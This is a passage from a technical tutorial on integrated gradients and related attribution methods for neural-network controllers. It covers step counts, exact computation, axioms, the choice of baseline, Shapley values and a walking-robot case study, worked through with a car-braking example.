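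The responsive part covers 0.278 of the path. There the slopes are 0.1 for speed and −0.02 for the gap, so the average slopes over the whole path are 0.0278 and −0.00556. Multiplying by the changes in the inputs gives

speed: 20 × 0.0278 = 0.556

gap: −80 × −0.00556 = 0.444

The attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires. Compared with an empty road, the closing speed accounts for slightly more of the braking than the short gap does. The gap's attribution is positive because the gap is smaller than on the empty road, and a smaller gap means more braking.

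Large networks saturate in the same way. The Unofficial Google Data Science blog post *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes an image classifier that gives a photograph a score of 0.999961 for the label "fireboat". The slopes at the photograph, multiplied by the pixel values, sum to only 0.000046. As the image darkens towards black, the score stays almost flat until the brightness falls below about a fifth of its original value. Nearly all the useful slopes are in that dark range, which contains only 10 of the 50 steps in the post's sample code.

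### Choosing the number of steps

Too few steps can misjudge how much of the path is responsive. For the braking case, right-endpoint sums give these results:

| Steps | Speed | Gap | Total (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.56 | 0.448 | 1.008 |

With 2 steps, both points fall where the slopes are zero, so none of the braking is attributed to any input. With 5 steps, two points fall in the responsive part, so the sum treats 40 per cent of the path as responsive instead of 28 per cent. Adding steps does not always reduce the error immediately, and 20 steps give a worse total than 10. The completeness check reveals all of these errors because it compares the total with the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, which takes only two runs of the controller to compute.

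Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the check and report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent, although their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The number varies widely in later work. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of Earth-system models, suggests 8 steps for interactive use on a graphics processor. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), three families of language models needed about 500 steps and a fourth needed 1,000. A controller with a dozen sensor inputs takes so little compute to run that an engineer can use 1,000 steps. For a large network with camera input, it helps to run the controller along the path first and plot the output, which shows where the steps are needed.

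A percentage tolerance is unreliable when the output barely differs from its baseline value, because the error is divided by that small difference. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026), a study of porous crystals, sets a minimum for the divisor. For one of its networks, attributions to all inputs together met a 5 per cent tolerance in 96.4 per cent of cases with 256 steps and 99.2 per cent with 512. A controller's tolerance can also be absolute, for example 0.01 of full braking.

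Passing the completeness check does not show that the individual attributions are accurate, since errors in different inputs can cancel. Suppose a command depends on two sensor readings p and q, and both rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input:

F = min(p, 0.5) + max(q − 0.5, 0)

The command responds only to p in the first half of the path and only to q in the second, so each should receive an attribution of 0.5. A right-endpoint sum with one step evaluates the gradient only at the end of the path, which gives 0 to p and 1 to q. With five steps, p receives 0.4 and q receives 0.6. The attributions add up to exactly 1 in both cases, so checking the total does not reveal these errors.

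Repeating the calculation with more steps and comparing each attribution reveals the problem. With 25 steps, the attribution to p is 0.48, up from 0.4 with five, so five steps were too few. The crystal study uses this kind of test and accepts a score only if it changes by no more than 5 per cent, plus a small fixed allowance, between two step counts. *GNN-VIEW* measures the correlation between attributions computed with m and 2m steps.

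### Exact computation and the error of the usual sum

The approximation is unnecessary for a network made of ReLU units and linear layers. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, use the fact that such a network is linear between kinks. Along a straight line, the input to a first-layer ReLU unit changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once, at a point given by a simple equation. These points divide the line into pieces. Repeating the calculation within each piece finds the kinks of the next layer, and so on to the output.

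The gradient is constant within each final piece, so the algorithm computes one gradient per piece, multiplies it by the change in each input across that piece, and adds up the results. The hand calculation for the braking controller is a small example of this method. The controller's two ReLU units have kinks at 0.556 and 0.833, so three gradients give the exact answer.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used exact values to measure the error of the usual approximation. They tested three image classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a black image as the baseline. For the completeness check, they increased the number of steps until the attributions approximately summed to the change in output. The mean relative errors were still 24.95, 24.05 and 45.34 per cent. With 3,072 inputs per image, many errors in individual attributions can cancel in the sum.

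These figures come from classifiers, and a controller with few inputs may do much better or worse. They also come from left-endpoint sums, which include the baseline but not the actual input, whereas the formula of Sundararajan and colleagues uses right endpoints. In a second experiment, left and right sums needed similar numbers of steps to stay within 5 per cent of the exact attributions, and the trapezoidal rule, which averages the two sums, needed fewer.

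| Network | Left endpoints | Right endpoints | Trapezoidal rule | Pieces in the exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 137 | 139 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 150 | 148 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 269 | 278 | 223 | 14,065 |

These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps, so they understate the difficulty of the worst cases. For every network, the trapezoidal rule was also less accurate on some images. It offers no improvement in the saturated braking case, because the slopes are zero at both ends of the path, so all three rules give the same total.

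Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend computing exact attributions on a test set before deployment, using them to choose a step count, and sampling with that count during operation. Their exact algorithm took seconds on the networks they tested, but the supplement to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports more than an hour for very large image networks. *SyReNN* (2021) describes a tool that can compute the exact attributions.

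The same division into pieces also shows where a controller changes its decision. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to ACAS Xu, a network that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. Along one line of approach, they found a stretch that sampling had missed, where the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong one and back. Before attributing a decision, an engineer can examine the path from baseline to input in the same way to find any intermediate situations where the controller behaves unexpectedly.

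The method does not cover smooth units such as tanh. Feng and colleagues obtain exact attributions differently, by designing a network whose output is a polynomial in its inputs. With L layers of squaring operations, 2^(L−1) carefully placed gradient evaluations are enough, so a network with three such layers needs four. This requires a purpose-built network, and they tested it on graph data, not on control.

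### The axioms and the choice of a straight line

Accurate arithmetic does not explain why anyone should want this particular integral. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it with axioms. Integrated gradients satisfy both parts of their sensitivity axiom, so an input that alone changes the output receives credit and an input that the function ignores receives none. They also satisfy completeness and three further requirements:

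- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same output for every input receive the same attributions, however their weights differ.
- **Linearity:** if an output is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The attributions for "brake minus continue" are therefore the attributions for braking minus those for continuing.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values at both the baseline and the input.

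Implementation invariance excludes alternatives such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Both methods pass credit backwards through the network using finite differences instead of gradients. Finite differences do not obey the chain rule, so these methods can give different attributions to two networks with identical behaviour.

The integrated gradients formula was used earlier in economics to divide the cost of a joint project among users whose demands all affect the total. The Aumann-Shapley method raises all demands in proportion from zero to their actual levels, and charges each user their own demand multiplied by its average marginal cost along the way. In integrated gradients, inputs replace users and the controller's output replaces the cost. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that the two formulas are identical.

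Sundararajan and colleagues drew on this literature to argue that only integrated gradients satisfy a particular set of properties. A path method adds up slopes along a route from the baseline to the input, and the route need not be straight. They stated that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second part of sensitivity, and that the straight line, which integrated gradients use, is the only path that preserves symmetry. Mathematicians later found that neither result holds as stated.

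Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, trace the error about path methods to a theorem borrowed from cost-sharing theory, which assumes that higher demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A controller's output can fall as an input rises, so negative attributions must be allowed. Without the economic assumptions, a path that doubles back also satisfies the axioms, although the theorem does not cover it. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the result by requiring that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as any input moves from its baseline value towards its actual value. The remaining methods are averages over monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction.

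The symmetry result fails for a different reason. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the symmetry axiom restricts the path only when two inputs share the same baseline value and the same actual value, so the path can bend in all other cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add the axiom that attributions must not depend on units, such as metres or kilometres, or on where a scale has its zero. They show that among methods that use a single monotone path, only the straight line satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

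Lerma and Lucas also correct the conditions for completeness. Completeness holds if the output changes at a limited rate and has well-defined slopes at almost every point of the path. A controller that uses the larger of two sensor readings, max(x, y), can violate the second condition. If the sensors agree at both the baseline and the input, the whole path runs along the kink where x = y. The function can be written as ReLU(x − y) + y or as ReLU(y − x) + x. Standard software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so the attribution goes entirely to y in the first version and entirely to x in the second. The total is correct in both, but the same function gets different attributions, which violates implementation invariance.

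### What the axioms leave open

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided between the inputs. In the braking case, raising the speed from 0 to 20 first leaves the command at 0 because the gap is still 100 metres. Shortening the gap then raises the command to 1, so the entire attribution goes to the gap. If the gap changes first, the entire attribution goes to speed. Both routes are monotone paths, and their attributions sum to 1. Averaging the two orders gives the Shapley value, which is 0.5 for each input, compared with 0.556 and 0.444 for the straight line.

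Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ more than this. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of 0 for both inputs and actual values of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it determines the minimum along the whole path, while Shapley values divide the credit equally. The researchers concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn similarly doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and suggest choosing one whose axioms suit the application.

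The attributions also depend on how engineers encode each input. Suppose the braking controller receives 1/d instead of d and converts it back internally. The car behaves as before, and the baseline and actual situation are unchanged. But a straight line in 1/d pairs each intermediate speed with a different gap, and the attributions become 0.72 for speed and 0.28 for the gap. The axiom about units does not prevent this because it covers only rescaling and shifting. Reports of integrated gradients should therefore state how each input is encoded.

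An input's attribution can differ from the effect of resetting that input to its baseline value. The gap's attribution is 0.444, but restoring the gap to 100 metres while the speed stays at 20 would reduce the braking by 1. Restoring only the speed would also reduce it by 1. Both departures from the baseline are therefore necessary for the braking, which two attributions that sum to 1 cannot show. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not describe interactions between inputs or the logic that combines them.

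The axioms also do not guarantee that attributions are stable over time. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for networks with ReLU units there may be no fixed limit on how fast the attributions change with the input. Two nearly identical consecutive observations can then receive noticeably different attributions.

The path can also pass through inputs that never occur. In the braking case every intermediate point is an ordinary traffic situation, but some robot controllers receive a joint angle as its cosine and sine. If the baseline angle is 0 degrees and the actual angle is 180, the pair moves in a straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and passes through (0, 0), which is not the cosine and sine of any angle. The network was not trained on such an input, so its slopes there may have little to do with how it controls the robot. Sarpong and Commey warn of this problem for straight paths in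 general. The completeness check cannot detect it, because the attributions sum correctly even when the intermediate inputs are impossible.

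## Choosing the baseline, and how it changes the answer

Integrated gradients explain the difference between a network's output for a given input and its output for a baseline input, so changing the baseline changes what is explained. An engineer who asks why the car braked also has to say what it might have done instead, and in what situation. For the braking controller, switching between reasonable baselines can move all the attribution from the closing speed to the gap.

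### One braking decision, five baselines

The table uses the decision from the previous section, in which the controller brakes fully at a closing speed of 20 metres per second and a gap of 20 metres. The command is 0 at every baseline, so each pair of attributions sums to 1.

| Baseline | Closing speed | Gap | Attribution to speed | Attribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 m/s | 0 m | 1.25 | −0.25 |
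| Same gap, matched speeds | 0 m/s | 20 m | 1 | 0 |
| Same closing speed, long gap | 20 m/s | 100 m | 0 | 1 |
| Average state | 2 m/s | 50 m | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Empty road | 0 m/s | 100 m | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The brake goes from fully off at each baseline to fully on at the actual state, so an input's attribution equals its share of the change in the score, 0.1v − 0.02d. From the average state, the higher speed adds 1.8 to the score and the shorter gap adds 0.6, so their attributions are 0.75 and 0.25. From all zeros, the speed adds 2 and the gap subtracts 0.4, so the attributions are 1.25 and −0.25.

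The negative attribution comes from the baseline, not from a fault in the controller. A baseline gap of zero means the car is touching the vehicle ahead, so a gap of 20 metres is a reason to brake less by comparison. The arithmetic is right, but the result doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the controller reacted to a dangerously short gap.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero and the input conveys a complete absence of signal. All five baselines give an output near zero, including the one that represents a collision. The absence of signal is harder to define for a controller than for an image classifier, because a black image contains no objects, while no value of a gap or a joint angle clearly represents the absence of anything.

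Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, found the same dependence in a much larger network. They trained it to estimate the global mean temperature, without natural year-to-year variation, from a map of one simulated year. Its estimate for 2022 was 15.4°C. With a map of zeros as the baseline, where the output was about 0°C, the zone between 55°S and 55°N received most of the attribution. With the average map for 1850–1880 (output 14.1°C), the Himalayas and eastern Asia stood out, although the Himalayas had received little attribution with the zero baseline. With the average map for 2070–2100, most of the globe received negative attributions because 2022 was 2.6°C cooler.

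They argue that choosing a baseline matters more for continuous outputs than for classifiers. A classifier's categories already provide the alternatives, but someone has to decide what to compare a temperature or a braking level with. A controller that picks from a list of actions falls in between, because the list provides the alternative action but the engineer still has to choose the alternative situation.

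### Candidates for a controller

Zeros are the usual baseline for time series, according to *TIMING* (2025), and the walking-robot study also used them. With this baseline, each attribution is the input's value multiplied by its average slope, so an input whose value is zero never receives credit. For example, a car exactly in the middle of its lane has a lateral offset of zero, so the offset receives zero attribution even though it may be the reason the controller holds the wheel straight.

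The meaning of zero also depends on how the inputs are preprocessed. If preprocessing subtracts each input's mean, a vector of zeros represents the average state, as Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. The same analysis code can therefore compare a braking decision with a collision in one project and with average traffic in another.

An equilibrium is a state in which the closed loop would stay at rest, such as a pendulum balanced upright or a drone hovering level. Using it as the baseline shows what moved the controller away from steady operation. This works well when there is only one equilibrium. Car following has many, because any gap is steady when the speeds match and the brake is off. The table includes two of them, the empty road and the same gap with matched speeds, and they produce different attributions.

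The system may also never visit its equilibrium. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables. Its all-zero state is an unstable equilibrium, away from all the states the system passes through. Attributions that use it as the baseline therefore explain how the network's output differs from its output at a state that never occurs.

With the average state as the baseline, integrated gradients explain the controller's output by how the current state differs from the average. But the average can itself be unusual. If half the recorded obstacles are two metres to the left of the car and half are two metres to the right, the average obstacle is directly ahead. Higgs and colleagues note that averages like this, which match no recorded state, are common when there are many inputs.

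For investigating an incident, a safe version of the same scene is often the most informative baseline, because it keeps everything else fixed. But an input with the same value in both scenes cannot receive credit, so the result depends largely on which inputs the engineer changes to make the scene safe. Matching only the speeds gives all the credit to speed, while lengthening only the gap gives it all to the gap. Each result attributes the change in the controller's output relative to that baseline, and neither is evidence that the controller ignores the other input.

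In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic way to choose the baseline. They argue that a neutral baseline for a classifier must lie on the decision boundary, where the network favours no class. Their algorithm searches for points on the boundary and selects one for each input. They tested it only on synthetic data.

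The corresponding boundary for the braking controller is the line where braking begins, and it contains infinitely many states. If the engineer uses the nearest one as the baseline, the result depends on the units used to measure distance. In metres and metres per second, the nearest state has a closing speed of 4.6 and a gap of 23, and speed receives 0.96 of the credit. If the engineer first divides the inputs by their typical spreads of 5 metres per second and 30 metres, the nearest state has a closing speed of 13.4 and a gap of 67, and speed receives 0.41.

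The remaining candidate is a distribution of states. A method called expected gradients draws many baselines from recorded data, computes integrated gradients from each and averages the results. The attributions then sum to

F(x) − average of F(x′)

where x′ ranges over the drawn baselines. They explain why the car braked harder than it usually does. If the brake was fully on in a tenth of the drawn states and off in the rest, full braking leaves only 0.9 to explain. A set of motorway recordings and a set of city recordings would give different answers, so the data need the same justification as a single baseline.

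Averaging over baselines can also hide how the individual comparisons assign credit. Suppose half the baselines have the same gap as the case being explained but matched speeds, and the other half have the same closing speed but a long gap. Expected gradients would give 0.5 to each input, although every individual comparison gives all the credit to one input.

### Impossible states along the path

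Even when both ends of the path are ordinary driving situations, the points between them may not be. The previous section gave the example of an angle encoded as a cosine and a sine. The same problem arises whenever one input determines another, and it can change the attributions completely.

Suppose a braking network receives the closing speed v and its square, s, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The baseline is v = 0 and s = 0, and the actual input is v = 20 and s = 400. Halfway along the straight line between them, the network receives v = 10 and s = 200. The square of 10 is 100, so no car could produce this pair of readings.

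Consider two networks that could result from training:

A = v/20

B = v/20 + 0.00001875 × (s − v²)²

In every possible state, s equals v², so the extra term in B and its slopes are zero. The two networks therefore command identical braking, and no test drive could distinguish them. Along the straight path, however, integrated gradients attribute all of A's command to speed and all of B's to the squared speed. Both sets of attributions sum to 1.

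Training does not favor A over B, because they agree on every state in the training data. The difference in their slopes comes from the network's architecture and initial weights. It would matter if a sensor failed and the two readings stopped agreeing, but it is irrelevant to normal driving. Implementation invariance does not resolve the ambiguity, because A and B differ on impossible inputs and are therefore different functions.

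How often this problem matters in practice is less clear. Higgs and colleagues regard it as established, but report that its effect on attributions in realistic Earth-system models is still unquantified. If the physical relations between a controller's inputs are known, an engineer can at least measure how badly the points on the path violate them.

### Shapley values and where they disagree

Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the inputs can be switched one at a time, also depend on the baseline. With the empty road as the baseline, they give 0.5 to each input, as the previous section showed. With all zeros, they give 1 to speed and 0 to the gap, and with the same closing speed and a long gap, they give 0 to speed and 1 to the gap. In this example, the choice of baseline matters far more than the choice between Shapley values and integrated gradients.

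The two methods can still disagree sharply from the same baseline, as they did for min(x₁, x₂), where integrated gradients gave x₁ all the credit and Shapley values divided it equally. Suppose the inputs are two speed limits, one from the road and one from the traffic, and the controller follows the lower. Integrated gradients credit the limit that was binding, while Shapley values credit both because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Either answer could be useful, but integrated gradients are more sensitive to noise when the limits are nearly equal. If x₂ falls from 1.01 to 0.99 while x₁ stays at 1, integrated gradients move all the credit from x₁ to x₂, and the Shapley values hardly change. Integrated gradients could therefore switch back and forth between the two limits from one time step to the next while the car behaves smoothly.

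Exact Shapley values require the output for every combination of switched and unswitched inputs, which means 256 combinations for 8 inputs and more than a million for 20. SHAP, a widely used family of methods and software, relies on approximations for larger models. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, samples combinations and replaces each "absent" input with values from a background dataset, which serves as a distribution of baselines.

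Mamalakis and colleagues found that integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline. They attribute this to their small network and nearly linear task. With different baselines, the two methods would have wrongly appeared to disagree. Sarpong and Commey therefore advise that, before concluding that two methods disagree, researchers check that both explain the same output from the same baseline and measure the approximation error of each.

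### Inputs that depend on one another

Switching inputs separately can produce stranger states than the straight path does. In the example with speed and squared speed, one combination has a closing speed of 20 and a squared speed of 0. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) compares two ways of filling in the absent inputs. The marginal approach draws their values regardless of the inputs that are present, so it can create impossible combinations. The conditional approach draws only values that fit the inputs that are present.

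The conditional approach also has a drawback, because it can give credit to an input the network doesn't use. Network A uses only speed, but anyone who knows the squared speed can work out the speed, so conditional Shapley values divide the credit equally between the two. The marginal approach gives the squared speed zero credit. An engineer looking for the input that affects the brake needs the marginal answer, while someone asking which information the decision reflects may prefer the conditional one.

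For reinforcement learning, Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional approach and draw the absent inputs from states that the trained controller visits. They reject the simpler method of replacing an absent input with a fixed placeholder, because a network trained without such placeholders has not learned to treat them as missing information.

Their example of a car at a junction shows how attributions depend on what the car is assumed to do when information is missing. A sign gives the direction and distance to the destination, and the car turns right. If the car would choose at random without the direction, the direction gets all the credit for raising the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1. If the distance alone would also have made the car turn right, each input gets half the credit.

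Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, tested this on a small physical robot arm that had to move a lever to a target angle. Its controller read eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. After the controller had learned in two simulators, they recorded 15 episodes on the arm. They explained the controller's actions at three moments, when the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever, and used the episodes without those moments as background data.

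The joint angles determine the gripper's position and therefore its distance from the lever. KernelSHAP ignores this dependence and can combine the joint angles of one moment with the distances of another. The researchers compared it with causal SHAP, which uses an ordering of causes supplied by the engineer. Their ordering placed the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the distances, and finally the lever's current angle. When the joint angles are present and the distances are absent, causal SHAP fills in distances that those joint angles would produce, so the joint angles receive credit for their indirect effect through the distances as well as their direct effect.

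For the same actions by the same controller, KernelSHAP generally attributed more to the distances, and causal SHAP generally attributed more to the joint angles. Under KernelSHAP, the distances accounted for over half of the total attribution magnitude for three of the four actions while the arm was pulling.

Remman and colleagues argue that including indirect effects can make explanations agree better with human intuition. Such agreement doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because the ordering itself favours the joint angles by placing them before the distances. At the moment of grasping, however, Causal SHAP ranked the lever's current angle lowest overall, which the researchers call curious because the arm needs the lever's position to grasp it. They suggest that the method gave some of that angle's credit to inputs earlier in the ordering.

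The software also required the researchers to specify causal relations they did not believe. They had to place the target angle in the causal ordering, although it depends on nothing else and affects none of the other inputs, and they had to treat the joint angles as a cause of the gripper opening. Causal SHAP is only as good as its causal model, but in robotics at least part of that model can be derived from the geometry of the machine.

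### Better baselines or better paths

Most proposed repairs change where the path starts, how it bends, or both. Guided integrated gradients bends the path by moving the inputs with the smallest slopes first at each step, to avoid regions where large, erratic slopes would dominate the result. According to Sarpong and Commey, the method keeps completeness but gives up symmetry. It also doesn't guarantee that the intermediate states are possible.

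Other methods try to keep the path close to real data. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) argues that expected gradients still use straight lines, which can pass through points unlike the data even when both endpoints are real. Its method routes the path through observations from the training set. Engineers could try the same with a controller's logs, which contain sequences of real states.

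A path through possible states would repair the comparison between networks A and B. If s equals v² all the way along, the extra term in B has no slope, and both networks attribute the whole command to speed. But the repair does not cover every case. Consider a third network:

C = v/20 + 0.0025 × (s − v²)

It also behaves exactly like A in every possible state, yet integrated gradients attributes its whole command to the squared speed along both the straight path and the realistic one. The inputs still depend on each other when the path follows the data, but each slope measures the effect of changing one input while holding the other fixed, which no real car can do.

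Kavak and Wachinger (2026) explain in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that changing the path shifts attribution between inputs only if the inputs interact. When the output is a sum of separate contributions from each input, as in network C, every path gives the same attributions.

Kavak and Wachinger also tested whether elaborate paths are worth the extra computation. Several recent methods construct a curved path from noise to the image using generative models, which learn to produce realistic images. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) selects the path by optimal transport, which matches baselines to inputs to minimize the total squared distance moved. Kavak and Wachinger point out that the exact solution consists of straight lines. Ordinary integrated gradients also uses straight lines, so any advantage over it would have to come from the choice of baseline.

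Curved paths brought no consistent benefit in their experiments, which covered three image datasets, two classifiers and nine measures of attribution quality. They replaced each curved path with a straight line between the same endpoints and ran 48 statistical comparisons for each of two generative models. For one model, the straight line did better in 33 comparisons and the curve in 3. For the other, the straight line did better in 10 and the curve in 13, with no detectable difference in the remaining 25.

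Changing the baseline helped much more. One measure tracks how quickly the classifier loses confidence as the highest-ranked pixels are removed step by step, and lower scores are better. The average score was 0.26 with a black baseline, 0.17 with expected gradients and 0.13 with a single image of random noise. Averaging over 16 noise images reduced it to 0.09 but took 16 times the computation. With the same amount of computation, averaging over 16 noise baselines beat averaging over 16 paths from one baseline in 40 of 48 comparisons.

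The advice to use random noise does not apply directly to controllers. Noise removes the objects from an image, but random inputs to a braking controller describe random traffic, some of it dangerous or impossible. As with images, an engineer should settle the baseline first and use a more complicated path only if it improves on a straight line between the same two states.

### Naming, justifying and varying the baseline

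A report of an attribution should name the baseline, justify it and show the result for a second one. It should give the baseline values in physical units, after undoing any normalisation, and the output at the baseline. "We used the zero baseline" is not enough, because a reader can't tell whether zero meant contact or average traffic. For expected gradients, Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist includes the distribution and the number of samples. It also includes the path and how the method fills in absent inputs.

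The justification should state the question as "why this action instead of that one, in this situation instead of that one?" Engineers should settle this question before they compute any attributions. In the braking example, the attribution to speed ranges from 0 to 1.25 across the five baselines, so someone who chose the baseline afterwards could support almost any account of the decision.

The second baseline should be one that a sceptical reader might have chosen. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) does this for networks that detect depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It compares a baseline of zeros, which represents no signal, with random noise that has the training data's mean and variance but none of its patterns over time.

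For the braking decision, a short report could read: "Compared with an empty road (closing speed 0 m/s, gap 100 m, brake off), closing speed contributed 0.56 of full braking and the gap 0.44. Compared with the same gap at matched speeds, closing speed contributed all of the braking." If two defensible baselines rank the inputs in the same order, the engineer has some grounds for reporting that order as a finding about the decision. Otherwise, the report should give both results and state the question each one answers.

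## Summarising a controller that reads sensor measurements

A walking robot that reads 64 numbers and commands 12 joints has 768 attributions for each set of commands. At 25 sets of commands per second, three seconds of walking produce 57,600. To make them readable, engineers combine them across joints, related inputs and time until a few percentages remain. Each combination discards information, and the ranking of the inputs can depend on how the attributions are combined.

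### What each way of combining discards

Engineers can add the attributions for different actions with their signs or as absolute values. Suppose a sensor reading raises one compressor's output by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3. The signed sum is 0, so it misses the change in how the compressors share the work. The sum of absolute values is 0.6, which reflects that change but doesn't show that total output stayed the same.

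Signed attributions, like slopes, can cancel over time, so most summaries use their absolute values. These do not satisfy completeness. If two readings contribute 0.5 and −0.3 to a braking command, the contributions sum to 0.2, the change from the baseline, but their absolute values sum to 0.8. If the first reading is reported as having 62.5 per cent of the importance, that is its share of 0.8, not of the change in the braking command.

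The importance of a group of inputs can be the total or the average of its members' importances, and the two can rank groups differently. Suppose each of 12 joint angles has an importance of 1 and each of three orientation readings has an importance of 2. The joint angles rank first by total, 12 to 6, while orientation ranks first by average, 2 to 1. The total measures what the whole group contributes, and the average measures what a typical input in it contributes.

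### Ranking the inputs of a walking robot

*Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* combines attributions in all these ways. The study trained networks by reinforcement learning to control a simulated A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a small dog. The networks learned to trot, to bound and to stand up after a fall. Their 64 inputs belong to nine types:

- the angle, velocity and torque of each of the 12 joints
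- the position of each foot relative to the body, and its contact with the ground
- the body's position, velocity and rate of rotation
- the gravity vector, which gives the direction of gravity relative to the body and so shows how the robot is tilted.

The researchers computed integrated gradients for every joint command at every time step, with a baseline of zeros and 25 steps along the path. They then added up the absolute attributions over the 12 commands:

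G(i, t) = Σⱼ |IGᵢⱼ(t)|

where i is the input, t the time step and j the joint command. Next they subtracted ε, the average of G over all inputs and times, and set any negative result to zero:

S(i, t) = max(G(i, t) − ε, 0)

Finally, they summed S over time, averaged the sums within each of the nine input types, and expressed each average as a percentage of the total of all nine.

Joint angles, the gravity vector, body velocity and rate of rotation together received about 80 per cent. The ranking varied only slightly across 12 motions for each skill. The same measurements ranked highest for trotting and bounding on ground with bumps of up to 3 centimetres, and at gait frequencies of 1, 2 and 5 cycles per second. When the researchers also gave a recovery controller readings from 0.16 and 0.32 seconds earlier, the current readings were much more important than the old ones.

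The study's plots show how the inputs' importance changes over time, which the percentages do not. The gravity vector matters most while the robot rolls over after a fall, and the joint angles matter most once it is standing. During trotting and bounding, the most important input alternates between joint angles and body velocity within each stride.

The 80 per cent figure depends heavily on the formula, which subtracts the average and so makes the importance look more concentrated than it is. If the average is 1, an input with a steady value of 2 is reduced to 1, an input at 1.2 to 0.2, and an input at 0.9 to zero. The first input is less than twice as important as the second before the subtraction and five times as important after it. The researchers subtracted the average to make their heat maps easier to read, but this also affects the percentages.

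Averaging within types also affects the shares, because the four leading types contain 21 numbers and the other five contain 43. If averaging gave each leading type 20 per cent and each of the others 4 per cent, using totals instead would reduce the leading types' combined share from 80 to 71 per cent.

The zero baseline is a poor fit for several inputs. The gravity vector always has a length of 1, so a vector of zeros corresponds to no orientation. When the robot is level, the vector is (0, 0, −1), so its vertical component differs from the baseline by 1 and can receive credit throughout an uneventful walk. If the baseline were an upright robot, the gravity vector would receive credit only when the body tilts. The robot's knees also bend only between 52.5 and 154.5 degrees, so a knee angle of zero is impossible unless earlier code shifts the scale. Repeating the analysis on more gaits and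 surfaces with the same baseline would not reveal either problem.

The ranking also excludes the phase signal, a clock that tracks progress through the stride, which each network receives for trotting and bounding. The researchers left it out because they wanted to compare sensor feedback. When they included it, it accounted for 28 per cent of the importance for trotting and 38 per cent for bounding, more than any type of feedback. The four leading types of feedback, which account for 80 per cent of the importance without the phase signal, then account for roughly 58 per cent for trotting and 50 per cent for bounding.

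Leaving out the clock also affects how to interpret the low-ranked inputs. Foot contact ranked low, but its timing correlates with the clock's phase signal, whose importance peaks as the feet land and lift off. The researchers suggest that the clock may be why contact mattered so little, and that contact may matter more on soft or muddy ground. It would therefore be risky to rely on this ranking to remove the foot sensors from a robot that has no such clock.

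### Retraining on the selected inputs

The researchers tested their selection by training new controllers on only the leading inputs, with a different set for each skill, and comparing them with controllers that received every input. The trotting and bounding controllers also kept the phase signal.

| Skill | Inputs kept | Overall performance with kept inputs | Forward speed with rejected inputs |
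|---|---|---|---|
| Balance recovery | Joint angles, gravity vector | 94.7% | Not applicable |
| Trotting | The same, plus body velocity | 99.1% | 11.7% |
| Bounding | The same, plus body velocity and rate of rotation | 93.7% | 5.9% |

All percentages are relative to the controllers with all inputs. The selected inputs were also enough for the robot to learn two new gaits, pacing and galloping. In tests where a 10-kilogram box struck the robot at 11 metres per second, the controllers with selected inputs performed about as well as those with all inputs. These results are evidence that motor encoders, an inertial sensor and an estimate of body velocity can support these skills, at least in simulation.

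The last two columns of the table use different scales. Overall performance for the two gaits is the average of five measures: forward speed, heading, body height, body orientation and joint torque. A robot that barely moves can do well on the last three. The trotting controller with rejected inputs reached 11.7 per cent of the full controller's forward speed and 57.3 per cent of its heading score. If it matched the full controller on the other three measures, its overall performance would be 74 per cent. Comparing 99.1 with 11.7 therefore exaggerates the advantage of the selected inputs, although they were still clearly better for walking.

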